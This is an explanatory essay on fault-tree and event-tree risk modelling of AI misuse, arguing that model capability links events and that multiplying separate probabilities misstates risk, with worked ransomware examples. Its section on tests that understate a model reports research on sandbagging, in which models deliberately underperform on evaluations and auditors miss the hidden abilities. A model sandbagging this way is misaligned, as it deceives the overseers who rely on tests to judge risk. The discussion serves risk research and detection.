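# Model capability as a shared cause in fault trees of AI harm

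## Fault trees of AI harm and the assumption of independent events

Fault tree analysis estimates how likely a particular failure or accident is. The analyst starts from the outcome to avoid, works backwards to the combinations of smaller events that would cause it, gives each small event a probability, and combines the probabilities by fixed rules. The method developed in American aerospace and missile programmes in the 1960s. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) recounts that an early calculation for the Apollo programme put the chance of a successful Moon mission so low that NASA gave up numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986. The nuclear industry began using such methods seriously after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the industry's standard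 manual, *Fault Tree Handbook*, in 1981.

Researchers have begun to build fault trees for harm from AI, such as cyberattacks that criminals carry out with a language model's help. The usual arithmetic is easy to apply to these trees, although it assumes that the small events are independent. That assumption may be reasonable for a valve and a smoke detector, but it doesn't carry over to AI harm, because many of the events depend on how capable the model is.

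### A small misuse tree

In a hypothetical case, a criminal group asks an AI model to help it extort money from a company by encrypting the company's files. The harm to estimate, called the *top event*, is that the group encrypts the files with the model's help. For this to happen, the model's safeguards must fail so that the group gets the help it asks for, the group must get into the company's network, and it must run its encryption software there before anyone stops it. Because all three events are necessary, an *AND gate* joins them in the tree.

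Getting into the network breaks down further. The group can send a phishing email that tricks an employee into giving away a password, or it can exploit a flaw in software that faces the internet. Either will do, so an *OR gate* joins the two. The events at the bottom of the tree, which the analyst does not break down any more, are the *basic events*. Here they are, with made-up probabilities for a single attempt:

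| Basic event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Safeguard failure: the model gives the help | 0.5 |
| A phishing email yields a password | 0.2 |
| A software flaw gives access | 0.125 |
| The encryption software runs unstopped | 0.4 |

At the OR gate, the analyst calculates the chance that both methods fail and subtracts it from one: 1 − (0.8 × 0.875) = 0.3. At the AND gate, the analyst multiplies the three probabilities, 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.06, so the attempt has a 6% chance of success.

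*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), one of the leading proposals in this area, uses the same two rules. It multiplies the probabilities of the steps along a path, P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ. Where a scenario has several alternative paths, it calculates the chance that at least one succeeds as one minus the product of their chances of failing. It also adds a "CHOICE" gate for cases where an attacker can try only one of the available methods, for instance because a second try would risk exposure.

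A *cut set* is a combination of basic events that together are enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any event would make it insufficient. The example has two minimal cut sets. Both include safeguard failure and the encryption step; one also includes phishing, and the other includes the software flaw. Listing cut sets requires no numbers, and *An introduction to fault tree analysis* treats the list as the qualitative half of the method's results. The two cut sets have probabilities of 0.04 and 0.025. Their sum, 0.065, is slightly higher than the correct probability of 0.06 because it double-counts attacks in which both phishing and the software flaw would have worked.

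An *event tree* traces the same events in the opposite direction. It begins with an *initiating event*, which the analyst expresses as a frequency per year, and follows what happens next through a series of forks. Suppose that criminal groups make 50 such attempts a year. Safeguards stop 25 of them. Of the other 25, an average of 7.5 get into a network, and 3 of those end with encrypted files. The top event therefore happens three times a year on average. Analysts often use the two kinds of tree together, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes. The event tree sets out the sequence, and a fault tree supplies the probability at a fork. In the example, the OR gate for network access is a small fault tree that supplies the probability at the second fork.

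The term "top event" has two meanings in the nuclear regulator's glossary (NRC, *Top event*). In an event tree it covers the safety systems listed across the top of the diagram, and in a fault tree it is the failure from which the analysis starts. Only the fault-tree sense applies here.

### What the multiplication takes for granted

The *joint probability* of two events A and B, the probability that both happen, is always the probability of A times the probability of B *given that A has happened*. An analyst who multiplies the plain probabilities of A and B assumes that they are independent, meaning that A happening does not change the probability of B. The OR calculation needs the same assumption because it multiplies the probabilities that each event does not happen.

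Everyday events are often not independent. Ana and Ben drive to the same office from opposite ends of a town where it snows on one winter morning in five. Each has a 60% chance of being late on a snowy morning and a 10% chance on any other, so each is late on 20% of winter mornings (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1). If their delays were independent, both would be late on 4% of mornings (0.2 × 0.2). The true figure is 8% (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1), mostly from snowy mornings, when both are more likely to be late.

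Snow is a *common cause* of Ana and Ben being late. Ana's lateness doesn't cause Ben's, but a manager who hears that Ben is late should raise the estimated chance that Ana is late from 20% to 40%. If the manager already knows it is snowing, Ana's chance of being late is 60% whether or not Ben is late. The two events are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once the shared cause is known, neither gives any further information about the other. If Ana and Ben shared a car, some dependence would remain even with the weather known.

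In the trees that follow, capability takes the place of the snow. Writing θ for how able the model is, conditional independence says that

P(A and B | θ) = P(A | θ) × P(B | θ)

for every value of θ. The correct joint probability is then the average of these products over the possible values of θ. The usual calculation averages first and multiplies afterwards, which gives a different number whenever both probabilities move with θ.

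A shared cause is only one reason why events occur together. *Terms and Definitions*, a glossary for analysts of external hazards from EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, distinguishes hazards that share a driver from those where one triggers another and those that merely coincide. The misuse tree could also contain a trigger. For example, a phishing email might happen to capture an administrator's password, which would make the encryption step much easier. An event tree can represent this fairly naturally because the probabilities at each fork already depend on the path so far.

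Common drivers are easier to miss. If the probability at each fork is conditional on the earlier forks, the product along the path is exact even when the events are dependent. But if an analyst takes the phishing figure from one study, the safeguard figure from a round of testing and the malware figure from an expert, the three figures are separate averages, and multiplying them assumes that the events are independent.

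Fault tree methods can account for an event shared between cut sets. In the example, safeguard failure appears in both cut sets, and an analyst who treated the cut sets as independent would get 0.064 instead of 0.06. Murray and colleagues avoid this mistake by calculating shared events directly. They can do so because the diagram includes the shared event, but fault trees usually leave out capability.

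### Uplift, and one model behind many branches

*Uplift* is the increase in an attacker's success, reach or number of attempts that comes from using a model. Measuring it requires a baseline, the same attack without AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the methodology to nine types of cyberattack and distinguishes three forms of uplift. Efficacy uplift is the probability that an attack succeeds with AI divided by the probability that it succeeds without AI. Volume uplift is the same ratio for the number of attacks per year, which is the number of attackers times the attempts each one makes. Target uplift is the ability to attack larger or better-defended victims, for which the paper gives no simple equation.

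In the invented case, suppose an unaided group has a 0.15 chance of getting into the network and a 0.2 chance of completing the encryption, so its chance of doing both is 0.03. With free use of the model, those chances rise to 0.3 and 0.4, and the chance of doing both rises to 0.12, an efficacy uplift of four. If the model also raised the number of attempts from 20 to 50 a year, volume uplift would be 2.5, and successful attacks would become ten times as frequent.

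The same model words the phishing email, looks for the software flaw, and repairs the encryption code when it crashes. An analyst who underrates the model has therefore probably set the probabilities for all of these steps too low. The estimated number of attempts may be too low as well, since a more useful tool attracts more users. The probability that safeguards fail also depends on what the model can do, but it is less obvious whether greater capability raises or lowers it.

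The nine cyber models give some support to this picture. Murray and colleagues found that the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed to the rise in estimated harm, in proportions that varied by scenario. However, the evidence is thin, because human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios, and language models made the estimates in place of experts for the rest. Murray and colleagues also advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The results reflect informed estimators' expectation that an AI model would help attackers at many points at once.

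### How current risk models handle dependence

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, reports that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent. It argues that this assumption is rarely justified because capabilities tend to rise together. For example, an AI model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. The paper does not support this judgement with a count of published models or a measured correlation, but the judgement still deserves weight because several of the people who wrote the paper, including Murray, also built the cyber models.

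When Murray and colleagues ask experts about a step in an attack, they ask for its probability given that the previous step succeeded and that the AI has reached a certain score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), which they use as a proxy for capability. Multiplying these conditional probabilities is much better than multiplying each step's average probability. The product is exact if no step can succeed unless all the earlier ones have. Otherwise, the outcomes of steps before the previous one could still affect the probability, and the question doesn't account for them.

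The simulation that combines the estimates also draws all its values from one expert at a time, so the estimates of an expert who thinks AI is powerful everywhere stay consistent from step to step.

The cyber models also leave out other links between events. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues explain that a common parent, such as the attacker's skill, can affect several steps, but for simplicity they left the more advanced ways of modelling dependence out of the cyber example. They also do not model how the number of attackers depends on the chance of success, although they would expect more people to try when attacks work more often. The cyber models include no safeguards and assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities. Murray and colleagues suggest that a later version could multiply by the probability of getting that access. Unless that probability also varied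 with capability, access would be one more event treated as independent.

Leaving links out is practical because a model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might be correlated. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters have ten pairs and ten parameters have forty-five. In the ransomware scenario, human experts estimated ten factors at five levels of AI capability, so each expert already had fifty estimates to make in each of two rounds. Asking for just one correlation per pair would nearly double the work. Jackson and colleagues also warn that the new parameters can be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of adding them. They take this as an argument for keeping models small.

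The forty-five pairwise correlations among ten factors are also a reason to look for a shared cause. If one variable drives all ten factors, the analyst only has to describe ten relationships with that variable, and the correlations follow from them.

The choice of diagram affects how easily an analyst can account for dependence between events. Touzet and colleagues review the classical techniques with AI examples for each. They use a fault tree to trace a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election back to its causes, such as convincing fake media and human overseers who fail to spot it. They use an event tree for the release of a model that can devise sophisticated phishing schemes, to trace whether criminals adapt it, whether existing defences catch the attacks, and whether critical infrastructure fails. They represent dependence between events with Bayesian networks, diagrams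 in which arrows run from causes to effects and each event has a probability for every state of its causes. In their example, the risk of a cyberattack depends jointly on the model's capabilities, the attacker's resources and the target's weaknesses.

Such networks become laborious as they grow, and their arrows are strong assumptions that are hard to check. When the analyst cannot name a cause, Touzet and colleagues suggest using copulas, functions that link several probabilities without changing any of them, though choosing the right copula is difficult. They too find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events.

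## Say what is uncertain about capability and which events depend on it

Capability can link the events in a tree only if it could have more than one value. The analyst uses a *capability distribution* to give each possible value of θ a probability. What the distribution represents depends on which AI model or models the tree is about.

### Four situations

Suppose the model in the ransomware example is either weak or strong. With the weak model, the group has a 0.2 chance of getting into the network and a 0.2 chance of completing the encryption. With the strong model, the chances are 0.4 and 0.6. If the two are equally likely, the averages are 0.3 and 0.4, the same as before. For simplicity, assume safeguards fail half the time with either model.

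If the model has been public for a year, and both testers and criminals have used it heavily, the analyst may know that it is the strong one. Capability is then a constant, and as long as nothing else links the two steps, the analyst can multiply their probabilities to get the chance of completing both, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The analyst still needs figures for this particular model. A phishing figure from a study of an older model would be wrong, but that error would not make the steps dependent.

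A newly released model is harder to judge because its tests may not have revealed everything it can do. If the analyst thinks the model is equally likely to be weak or strong, the chance of it completing both steps is the average of 0.04 and 0.24, which is 0.14. Multiplying the average probabilities of the two steps gives only 0.12.

Dependence can also arise when the analyst knows every model perfectly. If half of all attempts use the weak model and half use the strong one, the chance that a randomly chosen attempt completes both steps is again 0.14, because the same model helps with both. The capability distribution now describes attempts, so each model's weight is the share of attempts that use it. Criminals may prefer the strongest model, the one with the poorest safeguards, or one they can run in private. If nearly all of them choose the same model, θ is close to constant again. If a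 group uses different models for different steps, those steps are less dependent on each other.

A model that nobody has built yet can't be tested, so the distribution over its capability has to come from a forecast. A forecast with equal odds of a weak and a strong model would also give 0.14.

Real estimates often mix these situations. Over a year, criminals might use several familiar models and, from June, a new one. The analyst would then be unsure which model a given attempt uses and what the new model can do. Li's *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* describes a similar mixture in the wind loads on a building. The wind varies however much engineers know about it, but they estimate its pattern from limited records, and more records would improve the estimate.

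### Ignorance as a shared cause

When everyone uses one model of unknown capability, that capability does not vary, because it was fixed before any criminal used the model. It may therefore seem wrong to call capability a common cause like the snow that delayed Ana and Ben, since the events would be linked only by the analyst's uncertainty.

But the probabilities in the tree reflect the analyst's ignorance as well as chance. An analyst who learns that the group got into the network should now consider the model twice as likely to be strong as weak, and should raise the probability that the group completes the encryption from 0.40 to 0.47. The two steps are therefore dependent. Capability is also a cause in the ordinary sense, since replacing the weak model with the strong one would make both steps more likely to succeed.

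Engineers have met this problem before. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty *epistemic* if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and *aleatory* if not. They warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent, and that analysts may overlook this dependence if they misjudge which kind of uncertainty they have.

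Nuclear analysts call the effect the *state-of-knowledge correlation*. They typically estimate the failure rate of one pump from experience with all similar pumps, so if the estimate is too low for one, it is too low for all of them. In its 2008 guidance, EPRI tells analysts who simulate a plant to draw one failure rate per run and use it for every pump in the group. The industry's risk assessment standard, which the NRC sets out in its 2009 guidance on uncertainty, requires analysts to account for the correlation in all but the most basic analyses when they estimate how often a reactor core will be damaged.

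In several plant models that EPRI surveyed, the correlation raised that estimate by less than 10%, because most of the risk comes from cut sets without linked events. For pairs of linked events with fairly narrow uncertainty (a range factor of 3, meaning the high estimate is roughly three times the middle one), EPRI calculated that the effect stays below 10% only if the cut sets containing them contribute less than about 18% of the risk. With a range factor of 10, the limit is about 2%. In the ransomware tree, the share is 100%, because both cut sets contain two steps that depend on capability.

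Wilson and Hunt (2000) disputed this practice in the nuclear field. They argued that it overstates the risk when separate components share only a failure-rate distribution, and that assuming no correlation is more realistic and still cautious. Their argument is reasonable for pumps, which can differ in quality even if engineers look up their failure rates in the same table. It would also apply to two criminals who use different AI models, but it is much weaker for two steps of one attack that rely on the same model.

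Ignorance does differ from variation in how it affects a whole year. With 50 attempts, the weak model leads to one successful attack a year on average and the strong model to six. The overall average is 3.5 whether each attempt is equally likely to use either model or all of them use one model that might be weak or strong. (The earlier figure of three assumed that the steps were independent.) But the chances of a very good or very bad year are quite different:

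| | Average attacks | Chance of none | Chance of eight or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each attempt uses either model | 3.5 | 3% | 2% |
| All attempts use one model of unknown capability | 3.5 | 18% | 12% |

When criminals use a mixture of models, strong and weak attempts partly balance out over the year. If they all use one model that the analyst has underrated, all 50 attempts are more dangerous than expected. A simulation should therefore draw θ once per attempt for a known mixture of models, and once per year for a single model of unknown capability.

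The other difference is that testing can reduce ignorance about which model it is. If tests settled this, the dependence would disappear and the estimate would become either one attack a year or six, so testing can raise the estimated risk as easily as lower it. For a mixture of known models, more testing would not change the spread between attempts.

### When tests understate the model

*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test, for example by giving it better instructions, more computing time or a better *scaffold* (the software that lets it use tools and work in steps). *Under-elicitation* means that the model can do more than the test showed. This can happen because the tester didn't try hard enough or because the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

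Too little effort on elicitation can greatly affect measured capability. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, cites work by the testing organisation METR which found that, on certain tasks, differences in elicitation had a much larger effect than differences between model versions. METR also measures how long a task models can complete. It spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models, according to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), and still treats the results as lower bounds.

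Published research adds a further lag. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* also reports that Gringras and Salahshoor audited 4,766 papers. They found that the typical paper described capabilities 10.85 points behind the best available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. An analyst who fills in a fault tree from the literature may therefore underrate the model at every step.

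The evidence on sandbagging comes mostly from models that researchers built or instructed to underperform. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which auditors tried to identify which of five models were hiding abilities. In the first phase, they classified only one model correctly. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers told models to aim for particular scores, and several commercial models underperformed markedly. These results show that models can hide abilities and that auditors can miss it, but not how often models would hide abilities unprompted.

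Detection of sandbagging is improving. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) presents a way to recover hidden abilities without retraining the model, although a version fitted to one way of hiding them did not work on another. Developers have also begun to check for sandbagging. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that Anthropic checked for it during a 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview, before its staff could use the model.

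Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their risk estimates assume accurate tests. They warn that under-elicitation, including sandbagging, would be a "massive common cause of underestimation" across all their risk models. They predict that its probability would matter more than any other number once analysts included it, but they do not calculate the effect.

The ransomware example shows why they may be right. Suppose tests indicate that the model is weak, but the analyst sees a 25% chance that it is strong and the tests missed it. The expected number of attacks rises from 1 a year to 2.25 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 6). Adjusting each step separately for the same 25% chance and then multiplying would give only about 1.9. If the tests did miss a strong model, that error would affect every other tree that relied on them, so adding up many scenarios would not average it out.

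Tests can also overstate capability, for instance if a model saw the benchmark questions during training. An unskilled criminal group may also get less out of a model than a professional test team does. In a misuse tree, θ should therefore stand for the capability that attackers could get out of the model during the period the tree covers. This capability may increase after release as better scaffolds spread.

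### Sorting the basic events

To find out which basic events depend on θ, the analyst takes each event in turn and imagines replacing the AI model with a clearly more capable one. The attacker, target, tools, safeguard design and date stay the same, and any earlier steps have succeeded. The analyst then judges whether the event becomes more likely, less likely or stays about as likely, and should also write down how capability makes the difference. The explanation should be specific enough for a reviewer to dispute, such as "a better model writes more convincing emails" rather than "AI is getting better".

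The table sorts some events from the ransomware tree, and one from a tree of accidents with AI coding assistants:

| Basic event | As θ increases | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A phishing email yields a password | Rises | The email is more convincing |
| A software flaw gives access | Rises | The model finds flaws that people have missed |
| The encryption software runs unstopped | Rises | The model fixes errors in the code and helps it avoid detection |
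| The model takes a disguised request for a harmless one | Falls | The model understands requests better |
| A coding assistant deletes customer records by mistake | Falls | The assistant misreads fewer instructions |
| The company has no offline copy of its files | No change | The company made this choice before the attack |
| The login system accepts a password alone | No change | The company made this choice before the attack |

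Multiplying the average probabilities of two events underestimates how often they happen together if both become more likely as θ rises, or if both become less likely. It overestimates this if one becomes more likely and the other less likely. An event whose probability doesn't depend on θ can be multiplied in as usual, unless something else connects it to the other events.

Greater capability can make some events more likely in one way and less likely in another. Safeguard failure is one, because a more capable model may recognise more harmful requests but may also give attackers new ways around the safeguards. The encryption step is another if the company uses AI to watch its network, since a better model then helps both the attacker and the defender. It is best to split such an event until capability affects each part mainly in one direction. If the attacker and defender use different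 models, each model needs its own θ.

An event may also depend on capability so little that the analyst can ignore the dependence. To save their experts' time, Murray and colleagues did not estimate uplift for probabilities that were already above 85% without AI. Such a probability can grow by a factor of at most 1.18 before it reaches one. This rule is safe only for events whose probability rises with θ, because a probability that starts at 90% can fall much further than it can rise. Murray and colleagues also suggest leaving out frequencies that are limited by something other than capability.

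### Variables that move with capability

Several other variables tend to change along with capability, and it is easy to mistake one of them for θ.

Newer models are usually more capable, so release date is a rough guide to capability, but a small new model may be weaker than a large old one. If attacks succeed more often this year than last, the cause could be better models, worse defences or different targets. Murray and colleagues point out that capability and real-world attack figures are changing together, which makes it hard to attribute a trend to a particular level of capability.

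Jackson and colleagues assess the whole AI system, including its tools, scaffold and interface, because that is what people use. Tools may not affect every event the way capability does. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites a large study by Gringras of six leading models, which found that scaffolds had little effect on measured safety when the test format stayed the same. A new scaffold might therefore make attacks more likely to succeed without changing how often the model refuses. The analyst can define θ as the model's capability with a stated set of tools, or give the tools their own variable.

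A cheaper model lets criminals make more attempts, even if each attempt is no more likely to work. It also lets them buy more computing time per attempt, which can improve results on some tasks more than others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found only weak gains from larger computing budgets on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical questions.

Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run it privately, which makes its safeguards much easier to remove. The best open-weight models are also somewhat less capable than the best closed ones. An analyst who plotted safeguard failure against capability for both kinds together might conclude that greater capability makes safeguards hold, when they held because the stronger models were closed. Murray and colleagues recommend tracking the best open and the best closed models separately because they make different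 uses possible.

To check for a variable of this kind, the analyst can hold θ fixed and ask whether changing the variable would still change the event's probability. If two equally capable models differ only in openness, the open model's safeguards are still more likely to fail, so openness needs its own place in the tree.

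## Work out how far multiplying separate probabilities misstates the risk

Once an analyst knows which basic events depend on capability, they can calculate the error from treating those events as independent. The error may be a few per cent or a factor of several hundred, depending mainly on how steeply the events' probabilities change with capability and how many such events the harm requires.

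### The missing term is a covariance

A *capability curve* gives the probability of one basic event at each value of θ. Two steps of an attack, A and B, have the curves pA(θ) and pB(θ). An event's *marginal probability* is the average of its curve over the capability distribution, so P(A) = E[pA(θ)], where E stands for that average.

If nothing except capability links the two steps, the true joint probability is the average of the product of their curves:

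P(A and B) = E[pA(θ) pB(θ)]

An analyst who multiplies the marginal probabilities calculates E[pA(θ)] × E[pB(θ)] instead. Statisticians call the difference between the average of a product and the product of the averages the *covariance*, so

P(A and B) = P(A)P(B) + Cov(pA(θ), pB(θ))

We can check this with the two late drivers. Ana and Ben each have an average chance of 0.2 of being late. For each of them, the chance is 0.4 above that average on snowy mornings and 0.1 below it on other mornings. The covariance is the average product of their deviations, 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.04. Adding this to the 0.04 we get from multiplying their average chances gives 0.08, the true probability that both are late.

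The covariance is positive when both curves rise. If we draw two AI models at random from the capability distribution, the more capable one is at least as likely to succeed at step A, and also at step B. The stronger model's probability minus the weaker model's is therefore never negative at either step, so the product of the two differences is never negative. The average of this product over all possible draws is exactly twice the covariance, so the covariance can't be negative either. It is zero only if one of the curves is flat across the range of θ that the analyst thinks possible.

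The argument also works if both curves fall. If one rises and the other falls, the differences have opposite signs, so the covariance is negative. The same argument extends to a third step, because the product of two rising curves also rises.

When two steps have the same curve, the error depends only on v, the standard deviation of the step's probability across the capability distribution divided by its mean. The true joint probability is 1 + v² times the product of the separate probabilities. It is therefore 1% above the product if the standard deviation is 10% of the mean, and 25% above if it is 50%. For two steps to produce an error of several hundred per cent, the standard deviation has to be larger than the mean.

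### A small chance of a very capable model

That much variation is possible when a model probably helps attackers little but might help them a lot. In a made-up example, θ is high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. Each step of an attack has a 50% chance of success if θ is high and a 1% chance if it is low. The marginal probability that a step succeeds is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059.

For two steps, the true joint probability is 0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 0.0251, and multiplying the marginals gives 0.059² = 0.0035. The gap widens quickly as the attack gets longer:

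| Steps required | True probability | Product of marginals | True ÷ product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0251 | 0.00348 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.0125 | 0.000205 | 61 |
| 4 | 0.00625 | 0.000012 | 516 |

Before the attack starts, its first step has a 0.059 chance of success. If that step succeeds, the chance that θ is high rises from 10% to 85%, so the model is probably the capable one and the second step has a 0.43 chance of success. After two successes, θ is almost certainly high, and the third and fourth steps each have a chance of almost exactly 0.5. An analyst who multiplies the marginals uses 0.059 for all four steps, which ignores the evidence each success gives about the model.

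With 50 attempts a year, multiplying the separate probabilities of the four steps gives about one successful attack every 1,650 years. The correct average is about one every three years. If all attempts use the same model, neither figure describes a typical year, because there will be about three successes a year if the model's capability, θ, is high and practically none if it is low.

The error also depends on how likely the capable model is. For two steps, the true probability is 1.9 times the product if high and low θ are equally likely, and 1.1 times the product if high θ has probability 0.9. As high θ becomes less likely, the ratio rises to a peak of about 13 at a probability near 2%, then falls because an extremely unlikely model contributes few of the successes. Plain multiplication therefore understates the risk most when the analyst considers a capable model unlikely but such a model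 would account for most of the harm.

Errors of this size can remove a scenario from an analysis. Large fault trees have so many cut sets that software often discards those with probabilities below a cut-off. In *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (PRAs are probabilistic risk assessments), Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) warn nuclear analysts that the software may discard cut sets that matter if it compares the wrong products with the cut-off. In the invented case, a cut-off of one in 10,000 would eliminate the four-step attack, although its true probability is more than sixty times the cut-off.

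Multiplying can understate the risk only by a limited factor, because several events cannot all happen more often than the least likely of them. Two steps with marginal probabilities of 0.059 can't both succeed more than 5.9% of the time, which is 17 times the product. The maximum factor is much smaller for likely steps. Multiplication can therefore greatly understate the risk only if the product is well below the probability of the least likely step.

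### Steep curves and long chains

Capability θ may also vary smoothly. Suppose that each step's probability p is small and grows by a constant percentage for every unit of θ, so that log p = a + bθ, where b is the slope. Suppose also that θ has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average of exp(cθ) is then exp(cμ + c²σ²/2) for any number c, a standard property of the normal distribution.

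Setting c = b gives the marginal probability of one step:

E[p] = exp(a + bμ + b²σ²/2)

Multiplying k of these together gives

exp(ka + kbμ + kb²σ²/2)

For the true joint probability, the analyst multiplies first. At a given θ, all k steps succeed with probability exp(ka + kbθ). The slope in the exponent is now kb, so the average is

exp(ka + kbμ + k²b²σ²/2)

Dividing the true probability by the product leaves

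exp(σ²b²k(k − 1)/2)

The term k(k − 1)/2 is the number of pairs of steps, and each pair adds σ²b² to the exponent. Lengthening a chain from two steps to four raises the number of pairs from one to six, so the error grows much faster than the chain. If the steps have different slopes, each pair adds σ² times the product of its two slopes, so a pair with one rising and one falling curve reduces the ratio.

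The first column of the table gives the factor by which each step's probability grows when θ rises by one standard deviation. The other columns give the true probability divided by the product.

| Growth per standard deviation | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.39 |
| 1.5 times | 1.18 | 1.64 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| 2 times | 1.6 | 4.2 | 18 | 120 |
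| 3 times | 3.3 | 37 | 1,400 | 170,000 |

The analyst can lower the values in the first column by learning more about the model, because reducing σ has the same effect as flattening the curve.

The largest entries are not very reliable. If each of four steps becomes three times as likely to succeed with every standard deviation of capability, the true average comes mostly from models more than four standard deviations above the mean. Each step is about 125 times as likely to succeed with such a model as with a typical one, so the formula makes sense only if a typical model's probability of success at each step is well below 1 in 125. Few analysts could justify the shape they assume for the capability distribution that far from the mean. Real probability curves also flatten as they approach one, which limits the error.

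The formula also implies that multiplying marginals understates the risk more when the analyst splits the same attack into more steps. Suppose an attack's overall chance of success grows tenfold for each standard deviation of θ. If the analyst averages that chance directly, there is no error because nothing is multiplied. Splitting the attack into two equally steep steps and multiplying their marginals understates the risk by a factor of 3.8. The factor is 7.3 with four steps and 10.6 with nine, and it approaches 14 as the number of steps grows. Two teams could therefore agree about the attack and still report very different risks because one drew a more detailed tree.

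### A mild case from a published ransomware model

The ransomware model that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025 shows how small the error can be. In their scenario, criminal groups of about ten people break into small businesses through flaws in internet-facing software, steal data and encrypt files. Nine uncertain steps come before the final demand for payment. The table's baseline column comes from threat reports and expert review, and the columns for AI-assisted attacks come from language models standing in for experts. All are the most likely values, and the last column is their simple average.

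| Step | No useful AI | Best AI of late 2025 | Benchmarks saturated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% | 68% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% | 57% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 76% | 82% | 76% |
| Exploring the network | 85% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% | 69% |
| Collecting data | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Controlling the malware remotely | 90% | 93% | 93% | 92% |
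| Sending data out | 85% | 91% | 91% | 89% |
| Encrypting files | 80% | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| **All nine steps** | **6.4%** | **11.0%** | **14.1%** | **10.5%** |

"Saturated" means that the AI can reliably do every task in the two benchmarks that Murray and colleagues use. Multiplying down each of the first three columns gives the chance of completing all nine steps at one level of capability. If the three levels are equally likely, the true probability is the average of those three results, about 10.5%. Multiplying down the last column gives 10.1%, so plain multiplication understates the risk by only about 4%.

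The chain has nine steps, but their probabilities rise very little with capability. From no AI to saturated benchmarks, the chance of initial access rises by about a quarter, and the chances of several other steps barely change. Murray and colleagues did not estimate uplift for the four steps with baselines of at least 85%, so the small changes in those rows come from the simulation. Holding those four steps at their baseline values reduces the gap to 3%.

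Including the number of attackers increases the error. The most likely number of criminal groups rises from 10 to 12 to 18 across the three capability levels. Multiplying the average number of groups by the average probability of each step understates the result by about 11%, because more groups attack at the levels where attacks succeed more often.

These percentages are only illustrative. They are based on most likely values, which differ from means when the uncertainty is skewed, and they assume equal odds for the three levels for simplicity. The gap appears only if someone averages each step over the capability levels before multiplying. Murray and colleagues avoid this error by multiplying the steps at a fixed level of capability.

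The calculation also leaves out a lot of uncertainty within each level. With the best AI of late 2025, the 5th and 95th percentiles for initial access are 18% and 93%. If the steps tend to be high or low together within their ranges, the error could be much larger. In the extreme case where all nine steps sit at their 5th percentiles or all sit at their 95th, with equal odds, the true probability of completing them is 26%, while the product of the averages is 4.3%, a sixfold error. Real dependence within a level is bound to be weaker, since this case gives no weight to the middle of each range, but the 4% gap doesn't prove that independence is a safe assumption for ransomware.

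The ransomware figures and the invented four-step case differ mostly in how steeply the probability of each step rises with θ. Moving from low to high θ makes each invented step fifty times as likely, but makes the steepest ransomware step only 1.28 times as likely. Adding steps makes the error grow rapidly when the rise is steep, but the error stays small even with nine steps when the rise is shallow.

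### Alternative routes reverse the error

At an OR gate, where either of two events is enough, the same dependence lowers the true probability. The chance that at least one happens is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The covariance lowers the probability that at least one event occurs by as much as it raises the joint probability. If the two events in the invented case are alternative routes into a network, the independent calculation gives 0.059 + 0.059 − 0.0035 = 0.115, but the true figure is 0.059 + 0.059 − 0.0251 = 0.093. The second route adds less than the independent calculation implies because it tends to work when the first would have worked anyway.

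*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, by Zhenpeng Li (2026), proves a general form of this contrast. Li studies AI systems that handle network traffic in stages, for instance by detecting an attack and then identifying the technique behind it. If a mistake at any stage spoils the result, fewer results are spoiled when the mistakes fall on the same cases. In a redundant system, which fails only when every component fails, the same overlap makes failure more likely. An attacker who has to complete every step is like Li's staged system, and is more likely to succeed when the successes at each step fall on the same attempts.

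Some current AI risk models can make this error at OR gates. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the probabilities of the phases along each attack pathway, each conditional on the earlier phases succeeding, which is exact. But it treats phase probabilities as independent across pathways. If one AI model makes all the pathways easier, this assumption overstates the chance that at least one will work.

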